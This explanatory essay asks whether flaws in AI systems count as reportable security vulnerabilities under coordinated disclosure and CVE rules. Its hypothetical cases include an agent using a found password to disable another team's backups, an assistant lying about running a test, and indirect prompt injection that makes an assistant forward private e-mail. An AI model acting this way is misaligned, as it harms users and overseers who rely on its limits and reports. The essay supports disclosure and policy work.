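# Security Vulnerability or Safety Failure: What Counts as a Reportable Flaw in an AI System

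## How software flaws are reported and numbered

Software suppliers and security researchers have an established practice for handling security bugs. The finder tells the supplier privately, the supplier prepares a fix, and the details are then published under a number that anyone can look up. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have adopted this practice for some problems with their products but not others. Under a November 2025 policy, OpenAI (2025), the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, gives public numbers to technical security vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. It does not number jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block, or hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI asks people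 to report those through other channels.

Suppose one researcher finds that a company's chatbot app leaks files to other programs, and another finds a prompt that gets the chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Both findings are serious, but under a policy like OpenAI's, only the file leak can end up on the public list.

Terminology in this area varies. *FLARE-AI* (2026), by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, surveys twelve reporting systems and proposes a new one. It uses *flaw* as the broadest term, for conditions or behaviour that allow someone or something to violate a safety, security or other policy, with or without malicious intent. A *hazard*, in safety engineering, is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. An *incident* is an event that has already happened and has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. *Vulnerability* is the security profession's term, and the process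 developed for handling vulnerabilities needs the most explanation because proposals for reporting AI flaws tend to start from it.

### From discovery to patch

In a hypothetical but typical case, a researcher notices that a word processor crashes when it opens a document with an extremely long font name. The program has set aside a fixed amount of memory for the name and writes past the end of it. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and an attacker can sometimes use a carefully crafted document to run code on the user's computer.

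Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and keeping it secret. The researcher tells the supplier first and publishes after an agreed time for a fix. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since its founding in 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* explains that news of a flaw without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. Keeping the flaw secret is also risky, because someone else can find it.

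The researcher writes to the maker of the word processor and attaches a document that triggers the crash. The maker's staff then triage the report, which means they try to reproduce the fault, decide whether it is a real vulnerability and rank it against others in the queue. Some reports fail at this point because they lack the detail needed to reproduce the problem, or because the maker already knows about it. If the maker never answers, or if many other products share the faulty component, the researcher can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Some software makers also run a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for valid reports under published rules.

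While programmers write and test the fix, the reporter and the developer keep the flaw confidential, an arrangement called an embargo. OpenAI, for example, asks reporters not to share details during this period and promises to keep the report confidential in return. Embargoes have no standard length, and details may leak before they end. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join and as time passes, and it treats evidence that attackers are already using the bug as a strong reason to publish sooner.

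The bug often gets its number during the embargo, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE. According to the CVE Program's *History*, David Mann and Steven Christey of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, proposed such a list in January 1999, and it opened that September with 321 entries. It was needed because different security products and databases used different names for the same flaw, as many as ten according to an early magazine article that MITRE summarised on its website. Rijo (2026), in *CVE*, put the list at over 300,000 entries by October 2026. Each entry's identifier, the CVE ID, consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-109618.

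The CVE programme authorises other organisations besides MITRE to assign numbers within a stated scope. These are called CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs. Many are suppliers that number the bugs in their own products, as OpenAI does; others are open-source foundations, national response teams or bounty companies. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier of the faulty product, gets the first chance to assign an ID. If the maker of the word processor is not a CNA, it can ask MITRE, which acts as a CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers the supplier to make the request but will accept one from the discoverer if the supplier refuses or cannot be reached.

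On the agreed day, the maker releases the patch with an advisory, a notice that explains which versions have the bug and what users should install. The CNA must publish the CVE record within 72 hours of making the ID public. The record must name at least one product and give the type or cause of the weakness, preferably in the terms of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. The CVE ID identifies only the bug in this word processor, while the CWE entry for buffer overflows covers thousands of bugs in unrelated programs.

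The record then passes into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. NIST's analysts add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products, which lets an organisation check whether it runs any of them. The usual scale for severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. These additions came later than the list of vulnerabilities. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) date the formal schemes for naming products, classifying weaknesses and scoring severity to the mid-2000s. This history gives them hope that AI researchers, who have no agreed classification yet, can arrive at one.

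None of this protects users until they install the patch. CERT/CC therefore treats deployment as a separate phase, for which the *deployer* is responsible. Delay is risky because attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's researchers found attackers getting better at using AI to scan patches and exploit critical bugs.

AI has also made the queue much longer. By Google's count, suppliers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the figure for all of 2025, and that AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The database had fallen behind well before that. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025.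 Its staff added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear the backlog. Since April 2026, NIST has listed every CVE but analysed only those that meet its priority criteria. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one.

The CVE Program has meanwhile designed a six-month trial, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which would let AI companies assign CVE numbers to bugs they find in other suppliers' software. People must validate the findings, and the supplier must be told first. All of this concerns the use of AI to find conventional bugs. But anyone who proposes to report flaws in AI systems through the same channels has to consider how full those channels already are.

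### What the process takes for granted

The word-processor case went smoothly partly because ordinary software comes in versions. If version 7.2 has the bug and version 7.3 does not, anyone with a copy of 7.2 can reproduce the crash years later, and a company can check its version to find out whether it is exposed. The CVE record relies on this versioning. It identifies a product by details such as name, version and date, and it should also list the versions that contain the fix.

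The supplier can also repair the product. A programmer finds the line that copies the font name without checking its length and adds the check, and the malicious document stops working. Tests can confirm that the rest of the program behaves as before.

Keeping a flaw secret before the patch and publicizing it afterward makes sense only if an attacker is looking for a way in. A bug that makes a word processor print the wrong page number may infuriate users, but it goes to customer support and needs no embargo.

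Finally, people outside the supplier have to act on the flaw. A public number is useful because thousands of organisations that have never spoken to each other must all find and fix the same flaw. The CVE Program tells CNAs that they should disclose and number a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the CNA or the supplier has to act on it or assess the risk. OpenAI's practice depends largely on whether outsiders need to act. It generally assigns IDs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not to problems on its own servers, where its engineers can install the fix themselves.

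### How a language model differs

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its developer, the company or group that trains and releases it, uses a training procedure to tune billions of numbers on an enormous body of text, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. When the model gives a dangerous answer, there is therefore usually no faulty line to correct. Cattell and colleagues list the possible remedies as retraining the model, modifying its architecture or redefining its purpose. A developer can also put a filter in front of the model, which is quicker, but a filter that stops one phrasing of a request may miss another.

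OpenAI runs a separate bounty for safety flaws, but that programme can also require a specific fix. It will consider a flaw outside its listed categories only if the report shows a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who has found a broad tendency in a model's behaviour may have no such steps to offer.

Outputs also vary, because most chatbots choose among likely continuations partly at random. The same request can be refused in one conversation and answered in the next, so a useful report has to state how often an attack works. The ordinary process could cope with randomness alone, since programmers have long dealt with bugs that appear only when two operations happen to coincide. The greater difficulty is that everyone expects a learned system to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, whose supplier learns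 almost nothing from one missed message. Even thousands of missed messages may call only for fresh training data, but an easy recipe for getting any message past the filter is worth a report. They add that some failures are so bad that a single occurrence is enough. The spam example applies well to jailbreaks, where someone is trying to get past a barrier. It helps less when a chatbot gives a patient wrong advice about a drug, because no one is trying to evade anything, and how many wrong answers amount to a flaw is a matter of judgement.

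Most people use language models over the internet, on the developer's machines. The developer can change the model or its filters overnight without users seeing a new version number. This makes repairs faster, but it harms the public record because outsiders can no longer reproduce the flaw after the change. When developers release a model for download, each copy stays fixed and open to inspection, but they cannot correct the copies on other people's computers.

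Even the affected product can be hard to identify. The developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that people reach one model through many products. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people may use it on its website, through a programming interface or inside another company's code editor. To repair a flaw, the developer needs to know which of these the reporter was using, but most existing forms ask only for the model's name. The same attack may also work on several companies' models. Recipients do not share reports by default, so the finder has to notify each company separately. Researchers with such flaws asked the FLARE-AI team on multiple occasions where to send them, and the answer was often several places.

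### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and agents

Many attacks on language models exploit the fact that instructions and data both arrive as text. A model that summarises a letter receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the letter as one sequence. Developers train models to give some parts of the sequence more authority than others, but this training sometimes fails.

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the safeguards that the developer built in. The user might wrap a forbidden request in fiction or spread it over many innocent-looking questions. A *universal* jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, so the user does not have to find a new one for each.

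Prompt injection is the insertion of text that a model treats as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types this text, typically to override the application developer's instructions. For example, a customer of an online shop might tell the shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions and approve a refund. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, which is getting a model to produce output that its developer forbids. Some writers use the terms interchangeably, though the model's developer does not forbid the output when a shop's chatbot wrongly promises a refund.

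In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in an e-mail, a web page or a shared file, perhaps in white text on a white background, and the model follows them when the user asks for a summary. This is much closer to the word-processor case, since both involve a malicious document and an unsuspecting user.

The damage a flaw can cause depends on what the model can do. An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, often without a person approving each step. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction may give a misleading summary, but an agent with access to a mailbox may forward private emails to the attacker. This is clearly a breach of confidentiality, even though the cause is the model's learned behaviour. The same agent may also delete a year of emails with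 no attacker involved, because it misinterpreted a request to tidy up.

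## Four tests for telling a security flaw from a safety flaw

An agent that deletes a year of e-mail by mistake does the kind of damage that security teams exist to prevent, but nobody attacked anything. Whether this is a security flaw or a safety flaw depends on the test used. At least four are in use: whether there is an attacker, whether the flaw harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, whether it breaks a security policy, and whether someone can repair it with a specific change. The answer to all four is yes for the bug in the word processor, but AI systems produce cases that are harder to classify.

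### Five standard cases

- (a) *Malicious model file.* Someone downloads a model, and loading the file starts a hidden program on the computer. A model file consists mostly of numbers, but some formats also let it carry code.
- (b) *E-mail leak.* A stranger sends a message containing hidden instructions. The recipient's AI assistant, which runs on its developer's servers, reads the message and forwards private e-mail to the stranger. This is an indirect prompt injection.
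- (c) *Universal jailbreak.* One prompt gets several companies' chatbots to answer many kinds of dangerous request.
- (d) *Unfair ranking.* An employer uses an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, to rank job applicants. The model places members of one ethnic group below equally qualified applicants.
- (e) *Overreaching agent.* An employee asks an agent to speed up a slow database. The agent comes across a password and uses it to switch off another team's backups, although no one asked for this and no hidden text prompted it.

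### The four tests

Under the attacker test, a flaw is a security matter if the harm comes from a deliberate attack and a safety matter if it is unintentional. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, base their definitions on this distinction and illustrate it with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the recipient notices accidental corruption. An eavesdropper who alters the message can compute a matching checksum, so protection against eavesdroppers requires a code that depends on a secret key. Accidents and attacks need different tools, which is a good reason to keep the categories separate. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, also reserve the term "AI security incident" for events caused by attacks.

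The same flaw can cause accidents and enable attacks. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that a failure that occurs by accident once in a million times may occur every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. The person who finds such a failure cannot tell from the flaw itself whether it is a safety flaw or a security flaw. Qi and colleagues also concede that it is not always clear who counts as an attacker, since casual users sometimes provoke a system out of curiosity or for fun. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into posting offensive messages in 2016.

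The second test asks whether the flaw harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, which security professionals call the CIA triad. Bieringer and colleagues take their definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people or processes, integrity means accuracy and completeness, and availability means that an authorised user can get at the system on demand. Copying a model without the owner's consent breaches its confidentiality. Tampering with its training data damages its integrity, or its availability if performance drops far enough. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, relies on the CIA test when it defines AI security as protecting these properties from threats. It defines AI safety as making sure that a system behaves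 as intended and does no harm.

The CIA test does not require an attacker, so it covers the agent that switches off backups. Its weakness is that "integrity" can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, a system loses integrity when someone or something changes it, or its data, without permission. If integrity means accuracy in general, every false answer from a chatbot is a security flaw, and the test no longer separates security flaws from safety flaws. A jailbreak is hard to classify on either reading. It steals nothing and alters no files, so it harms integrity only if integrity covers the model's safeguards.

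The policy test avoids that argument. Under it, a flaw is a security flaw if it lets someone or something do what a security policy forbids. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes a similar clause alongside the CIA triad. Longpre and colleagues use a wider definition of a flaw that also counts breaches of implicit policies.

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability then depends on who writes the policy and what they call it. Suppose a developer forbids its chatbot to explain how to make nerve agents. A jailbreak that defeats this rule is a vulnerability if the rule is in a security policy, but not if it is in a usage policy. Counting implicit policies stops a developer from escaping the test by writing nothing down, but it also lets a reporter treat almost any reasonable expectation, such as fairness in hiring software, as a policy.

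The fix test is whether an identifiable party can make a specific change that eliminates the problem. It is more a rule of thumb than a definition. OpenAI uses a version of it in its safety bounty, which requires discrete remediation steps. Sidhpurwala and colleagues supply a rationale. They describe security vulnerabilities as static, because the weakness exists from the moment someone writes the code, and say the supplier should respond quickly once it is discovered. But safety hazards shift as society's expectations change. An answer that nobody minded when the model came out may look harmful years later, and it may offend one group and not another.

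Counterexamples exist on both sides. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, mentions a coding error that produced an invalid number and caused uncontrolled acceleration. A programmer can correct such an error, but no attacker was involved and the danger was a crash. Conversely, Bieringer and colleagues observe that most attacks on AI do not depend on the specific model. An input crafted to mislead one image classifier exploits a weakness that others share, and it is unclear who is responsible for fixing it. They add that some conventional vulnerabilities can also be only partly fixed.

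Defences against jailbreaks improve gradually. Computer Weekly reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. The fix test does not account for this substantial gain in protection. It also makes a flaw's category depend on the state of engineering, because a safety flaw would become a security flaw once someone invented a patch.

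### How the tests divide the cases

| Case | Attacker? | Harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability? | Breach of a security policy? | Discrete fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Malicious model file | Yes | Yes, potentially all three | Yes | Yes: change the loading program or the file format |
| (b) E-mail leak | Yes | Yes, confidentiality | Yes | Partly: the developer can block this leak, but the model may still obey planted text |
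| (c) Universal jailbreak | Yes, the user | Only if the safeguards' integrity counts | Only if the developer treats its content rules as security policy | No: filters stop known versions, and each developer needs its own |
| (d) Unfair ranking | No | Only if integrity includes fair and accurate output | No, though it may breach a fairness policy or the law | No: retraining may help, but existing copies stay as they are |
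| (e) Overreaching agent | No | Yes, the availability of the backups | Yes, if the policy limits what agents may do with access they find | Partly: the operator can restrict access, but the tendency remains |

Only the malicious file passes every test. Strictly, the flaw is in the program that loads the file, because it runs code when it should only read numbers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that hosting services such as Hugging Face use a format called safetensors, which stores a model's numbers so that they load safely. The unfair ranking fails all four tests on their ordinary readings, even though it can deprive people of jobs without anyone noticing.

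The attacker test and the CIA test classify the universal jailbreak and the overreaching agent differently. By the attacker test, the jailbreak is a security flaw and the agent's behaviour is a safety flaw. By the CIA test, the agent's behaviour is clearly a security flaw, because the backups are off, while the jailbreak's status is debatable. If a company's security team used one test and its safety team used the other, both teams might claim the same report, or neither might claim it.

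It is unclear what the fix for the e-mail leak repairs. The developer could stop the leak by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. But the model would still treat text in an incoming message as an instruction, so the next application built on it might have the same problem.

Longpre and colleagues define *hazard* and *vulnerability* identically, as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", and distinguish them only by which profession uses each term. By that definition, all five cases are both. The choice of word still matters, because the two terms are not interchangeable on reporting forms. Of the twelve reporting systems in the survey, four list only vulnerabilities as in scope: Anthropic's, Google's, CERT/CC's and one of OpenAI's two.

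### Attempts to separate or join the two fields

Some researchers have tried to separate safety flaws from security flaws more cleanly by the direction of the harm. Khlaaf, who wrote for the security firm Trail of Bits, takes her definitions from system safety engineering. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing the surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system. Qi and colleagues make the same distinction. By this test, the unfair ranking is a safety flaw and the malicious file is a security flaw, as most people would expect.

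A jailbreak can involve harm in both directions, since the user first defeats the model's safeguards and the answer may then hurt someone else. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this, classifying the origin of such a chain as a security failure and the later damage to the outside world as a safety issue. The direction of harm is therefore more useful for classifying the stages of an event than for classifying reports, because one report usually describes the whole chain.

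The same analysis led Qi and colleagues into a dispute about whether jailbreaks matter. Critics had argued that the bomb-making instructions extracted from jailbroken models were naive and impractical, so the public was in little danger. Qi and colleagues replied that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, and that breaking it is a security failure even if the instructions are useless. They wanted researchers to study the problem early because they expected more powerful models to make the resulting hazards worse. Their argument is a strong reason to take jailbreak reports seriously, but it works less well for classifying them, because a developer who builds no guardrail has nothing for an attacker to break. By this reasoning, that developer's model would have no security flaw, even though it would give the same instructions to anyone who asked.

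Lin and colleagues defend the attacker test on practical grounds, arguing that clear boundaries help funders and regulators match the remedy to the risk. Their examples are a medical AI system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases, and a self-driving car that is safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking. They class prompt injection as a security problem and use the term to include attacks that get a model past its safety filters. But they place misuse, which is the purpose of jailbreaks, at the intersection of safety and security.

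Khlaaf worries instead that AI companies apply security methods to problems those methods do not suit. Some researchers had proposed bug bounties that would rank AI harms using scoring schemes from security. Khlaaf objects that such scores are subjective, and that schemes like CVSS rate individual vulnerabilities without examining a system's design. A safety assessment starts from the harms that could arise in a particular use, and it can also cover attacks, since a security threat can count as one type of hazard. On this view, security work belongs inside a larger safety assessment whenever harm to people is the main concern.

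Khlaaf also rejects the common view that a system is safe if it does what its makers intended. Safety engineers look for harm that a system may cause while meeting its specification. For example, if an employer asks the hiring model for a ranking that matches the employer's past decisions, and those decisions were unfair, the model can meet the request perfectly and still be unfair. Sidhpurwala and colleagues define safety as both intended behaviour and the absence of harm, but in this case the model behaves as intended and causes harm.

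Putting every flaw in one category also causes problems. Bieringer and colleagues examined the common format for AI incidents from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which draft reporting standards build on. It has 29 fields, covering matters such as who suffered harm, but none for the attacker or the attacker's capabilities. A security team that received a report of the e-mail leak in this format would not learn how the attack worked, and could not judge which details to keep confidential until a fix was ready. As a compromise, Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend running separate safety and security processes in parallel under one risk-management function. They argue that the two kinds of problem need different expertise, but that isolated teams would miss risks that involve both.

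Loose terminology can also distort public policy. Qi and colleagues imagine a case in which academics campaign for "AI safety" regulation, assuming the term includes security, but officials used to a narrower meaning write rules that leave security out. Research funding already divides along these lines. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran a separate programme on defending AI against deception.

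Others suspect that the confusion is convenient for AI companies and "AI safety" organisations. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse them of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety terms and methods with vague alternatives, and argue that this lowers the standard that military uses of AI have to meet.

### The renamed institutes

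Governments have also changed where they draw the line between safety and security. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems from malicious actors. The new institute's scope included both. One of its four likely areas for early evaluations was societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, so the unfair ranking would have been a natural subject for it.

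On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes such as fraud, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". "Security" now meant the security of the nation and its citizens. Under the 2023 definitions, most of this work was AI safety, because it concerned harm that people might do with AI rather than attacks on AI systems.

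Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change. Ten days after the announcement, he said in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. The founding document makes it hard to fully accept that the team had always had these priorities. Kyle also acknowledged that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, so the new name did not commit the institute to the attacker test.

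The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from technology experts, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's announcement with American politics and found a similar message about being less risk-averse.

The United States followed on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). His reasons were openly political. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The department directed the centre towards "demonstrable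 risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and asked it to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, described the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". By November 2026 the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

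In Britain, the line between security and safety has since begun to shift again. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules that protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The changes would address the risk of losing control of AI, where autonomous systems evade human oversight. An agent can evade oversight without any attacker, so a cybersecurity law may come to cover a failure that the attacker test classifies as a safety flaw.

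## What the CVE rules count as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability may already cover an agent that does damage without an attacker, depending on how one reads the definition. It appears in the operational rules for CNAs, the organisations that assign CVE IDs. Version 4.2.0 of the rules, approved by the programme's governing body, the CVE Board, took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules distinguish requirements (MUST) from recommendations (SHOULD) and options (MAY), and most of the provisions on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations. Two CNAs can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same report without either breaking the rules.

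### The two halves of the definition

The CVE Program catalogues "technical, cybersecurity Vulnerabilities". The first part of its one-sentence definition of a vulnerability covers any product weakness, or combination of weaknesses, that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. After a semicolon, the same sentence adds a second description: conditions or behaviours that make it possible to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The sentence alone doesn't settle whether a flaw has to meet both descriptions.

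The first half of the definition is narrower. It requires a weakness, a product, a means of exploitation, and harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The word processor's buffer overflow meets all four requirements. The second half refers to behaviour, which suits language models, and doesn't mention a product, exploit or attacker.

The difference between the two halves of the definition matters for the agent that came across a password and used it to switch off another team's backups. The backups became unavailable, but nobody exploited a weakness to cause this, and the person reporting it may not know whether an attacker could. That makes it a doubtful vulnerability under the first half. It may count under the second half because the agent's behaviour broke a company rule against using other people's passwords.

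Rule 4.1.2 also supports treating the two halves of the definition as alternatives. Its examples of security impact include violating a security policy, alongside an attacker gaining access and a target losing availability. If breaking the policy is itself an impact, the reporter does not also have to show harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Some CNAs use only the narrower half. OpenAI, for example, mentions only those three properties when defining the scope of its CVE policy.

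How much the second half covers depends mainly on the word "implicit". AI assistants lack the decades of practice that have produced broad agreement on what users may expect of a word processor, even where no maker has written it down. A user might assume that an assistant will ignore orders in a stranger's e-mail, spend no money unasked and tell the truth about whether it ran a test. Obeying the e-mail is plainly a security matter, but lying about the test probably is not, unless an engineer relies on the answer and releases insecure software. The rules leave such questions to the CNA and list violations of a security policy "or claim" among the matters that call for its judgement.

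A developer's claims about a product can settle whether a doubtful case is a vulnerability. Under rule 4.1.4, a physical attack on a device should not normally count as a vulnerability, but it can if the product has a specific feature, supported claim or policy against that attack. If a phone erases its data after several failed logins, a way to bypass the erasure is a vulnerability. By the same logic, if a developer advertises that an assistant never sends e-mail without approval, researchers have a definite claim to test. If the developer promises nothing, the reporter has to argue from an implicit policy.

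The programme's editors had a similar argument in 1999 over cases such as *finger*, a network service that let anyone look up who had accounts on a computer. The service worked as its makers intended, and some administrators wanted it, but attackers could use it to collect user names. Whether it was a vulnerability depended on the security policy of whoever ran the computer. The editors kept "vulnerability" for problems under any commonly used security policy and added "exposure" for problems under some reasonable policies but not others, so the list became Common Vulnerabilities *and Exposures*. The 2026 rules define only vulnerabilities, so a CNA that meets a modern equivalent of *finger* has to call it a vulnerability or leave it off the list.

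### Rules that admit or exclude AI flaws

Eight rules do most to decide what happens to a report about an AI system.

| Rule | Instruction to the CNA | Force | Likely effect on AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | Agree when a supplier determines that a vulnerability exists | Recommended | Admits whatever developers acknowledge |
| 4.1.2 | Reject conditions or behaviours without a security impact | Recommended | Excludes most complaints about quality or fairness |
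| 4.1.6 | Reject bypasses of inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation, with exceptions | Recommended | Excludes many ways around filters |
| 4.1.13 | Recognise, if appropriate, vulnerabilities that arise from sociotechnical and other changes | Discretionary | May admit behaviour that people once accepted |
| 4.2.1 | Let the CNA with the most appropriate scope decide first | Mandatory | Usually gives the developer the first decision |
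| 4.2.2 | Assign an ID if there is reasonable evidence, the flaw is or will be public, and it is in scope | Recommended | Admits flaws, but mainly those that become public |
| 4.2.3 | Do not decide on the type of technology alone | Mandatory | Rules out a blanket refusal of AI |
| 4.4.3 | Assign an ID if a good-faith effort produces no clear decision | Recommended | Admits borderline cases |

Under Rule 4.1.1, if a developer decides that a prompt injection in its product is a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but there is no matching rule that they should accept a developer's denial. AI companies can therefore widen the category by acknowledging more of their own flaws as vulnerabilities. A denial still matters in practice, because the company that issues it is often the CNA with the first right to decide.

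Rule 4.1.2 probably excludes more AI complaints than any other. A chatbot that gets a historical date wrong gives nobody extra access and makes nothing unavailable. The same is true of a system that ranks job applicants unfairly, unless the employer has made fairness part of a security policy. The rule also protects the people who handle reports. Notes from a public forum in July (CVE Program, 2026) record complaints about ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities and about reports that demonstrated no security impact. But the rule offers little help when the dispute is about policy, because its examples of impact include a policy violation.

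Rule 4.1.6 makes sense for antivirus programs. Programs that recognise malicious files by their features are known to miss some, and assigning a CVE ID to each miss would fill the list without giving users useful information. Developers place similar filters around AI models, so the rule tends to exclude ways past those filters and is the obvious objection to assigning CVE IDs to jailbreaks. It has exceptions for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and for a specific vulnerability in how someone implemented it. For example, a filter that examined only the first page of a long document would have a specific fault that a programmer could correct. It is harder to say when a filter is weak enough to count as ineffective. The Board revised 4.1.6 for the August 2026 version to clarify it, but the rule still gives no threshold.

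According to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article from the security company Zafran, the programme's working group on AI suggested a way to apply this distinction to prompt injection. Injections that only get around detection generally would not qualify, while those that produce a classic security weakness, such as the exposure of personal data, could. Eligibility would therefore depend more on an injection's result than on its technique. Hidden text that makes an assistant write its summaries in verse would not get a CVE number even if it got past a filter, but text that makes the assistant forward private e-mail could, even if the developer objected that all filters are imperfect.

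Rule 4.1.13 allows a product to become vulnerable without being changed. Some old encryption methods became insecure as computers got faster. Attitudes have also changed towards protocols that send data as plain text, which engineers once considered normal, and the rules cite a 2020 record as an example. This is hard to reconcile with the contrast that Sidhpurwala and colleagues draw between static vulnerabilities and shifting safety hazards, because the rule lets a change in society's expectations create a vulnerability. An agent that runs commands without asking may seem acceptable one year and reckless two years later. But the rule is discretionary, so a CNA that sees no problem with such an agent does not have to follow the change in opinion.

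An agent's flaw can qualify more directly if it is an insecure default setting. Under rule 4.1.3, which the Board expanded in 2026, CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, particularly if the resulting behaviour is surprising or poorly documented. They may make an exception for a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. They should also not count well-understood changes that an authorised user makes. If a coding agent can delete files without approval by default and its maker barely mentions this, the default could therefore qualify. It probably wouldn't qualify if the user had turned off the approval step after a clear warning.

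Under the rules, general-purpose code written to do harm must not count as a vulnerability, because harm is its purpose. A legitimate product that someone has modified to become malicious, however, may count. This could cover a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. NVIDIA sees little other use for CVE IDs on models, but it accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may deserve one.

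Under the CVE rules, CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix is available, including for products that no longer receive fixes. The lack of a fix therefore cannot justify leaving a flaw off the list. The rules do use the idea of an "Independently Fixable" flaw, but to decide how many IDs to assign.

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must not assign an ID to a vulnerability that it does not intend to disclose, unless the flaw is already public or someone else will probably disclose it. A developer can therefore fix an obscure flaw on its own servers without creating a record. The rules recommend, but do not require, publication if the flaw could cause significant harm. Flaws in hosted services are eligible for IDs, and CNAs must tag records for products that exist only as hosted services. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 11 December describe how Google had followed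 Microsoft in publishing records for cloud vulnerabilities that required no action from users. A Board member could therefore cite two large suppliers that voluntarily assigned IDs to such flaws, while others worried that CNAs would misunderstand what the practice required of them.

Rule 4.2.3 names artificial intelligence and machine learning among the technologies that may not be the sole basis for deciding whether to assign a CVE number. We Speak CVE, the programme's podcast, presented this neutrality as a feature of version 4.0 of the rules, which dates from May 2024. The rule prevents a CNA from rejecting a leak just because a language model caused it, or a researcher from demanding a number for a wrong answer just because AI is new and alarming. Since the rule only excludes technology as the sole basis, a CNA can still cite closely related reasons, such as that a model's outputs vary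 at random or that the CNA cannot find a security impact.

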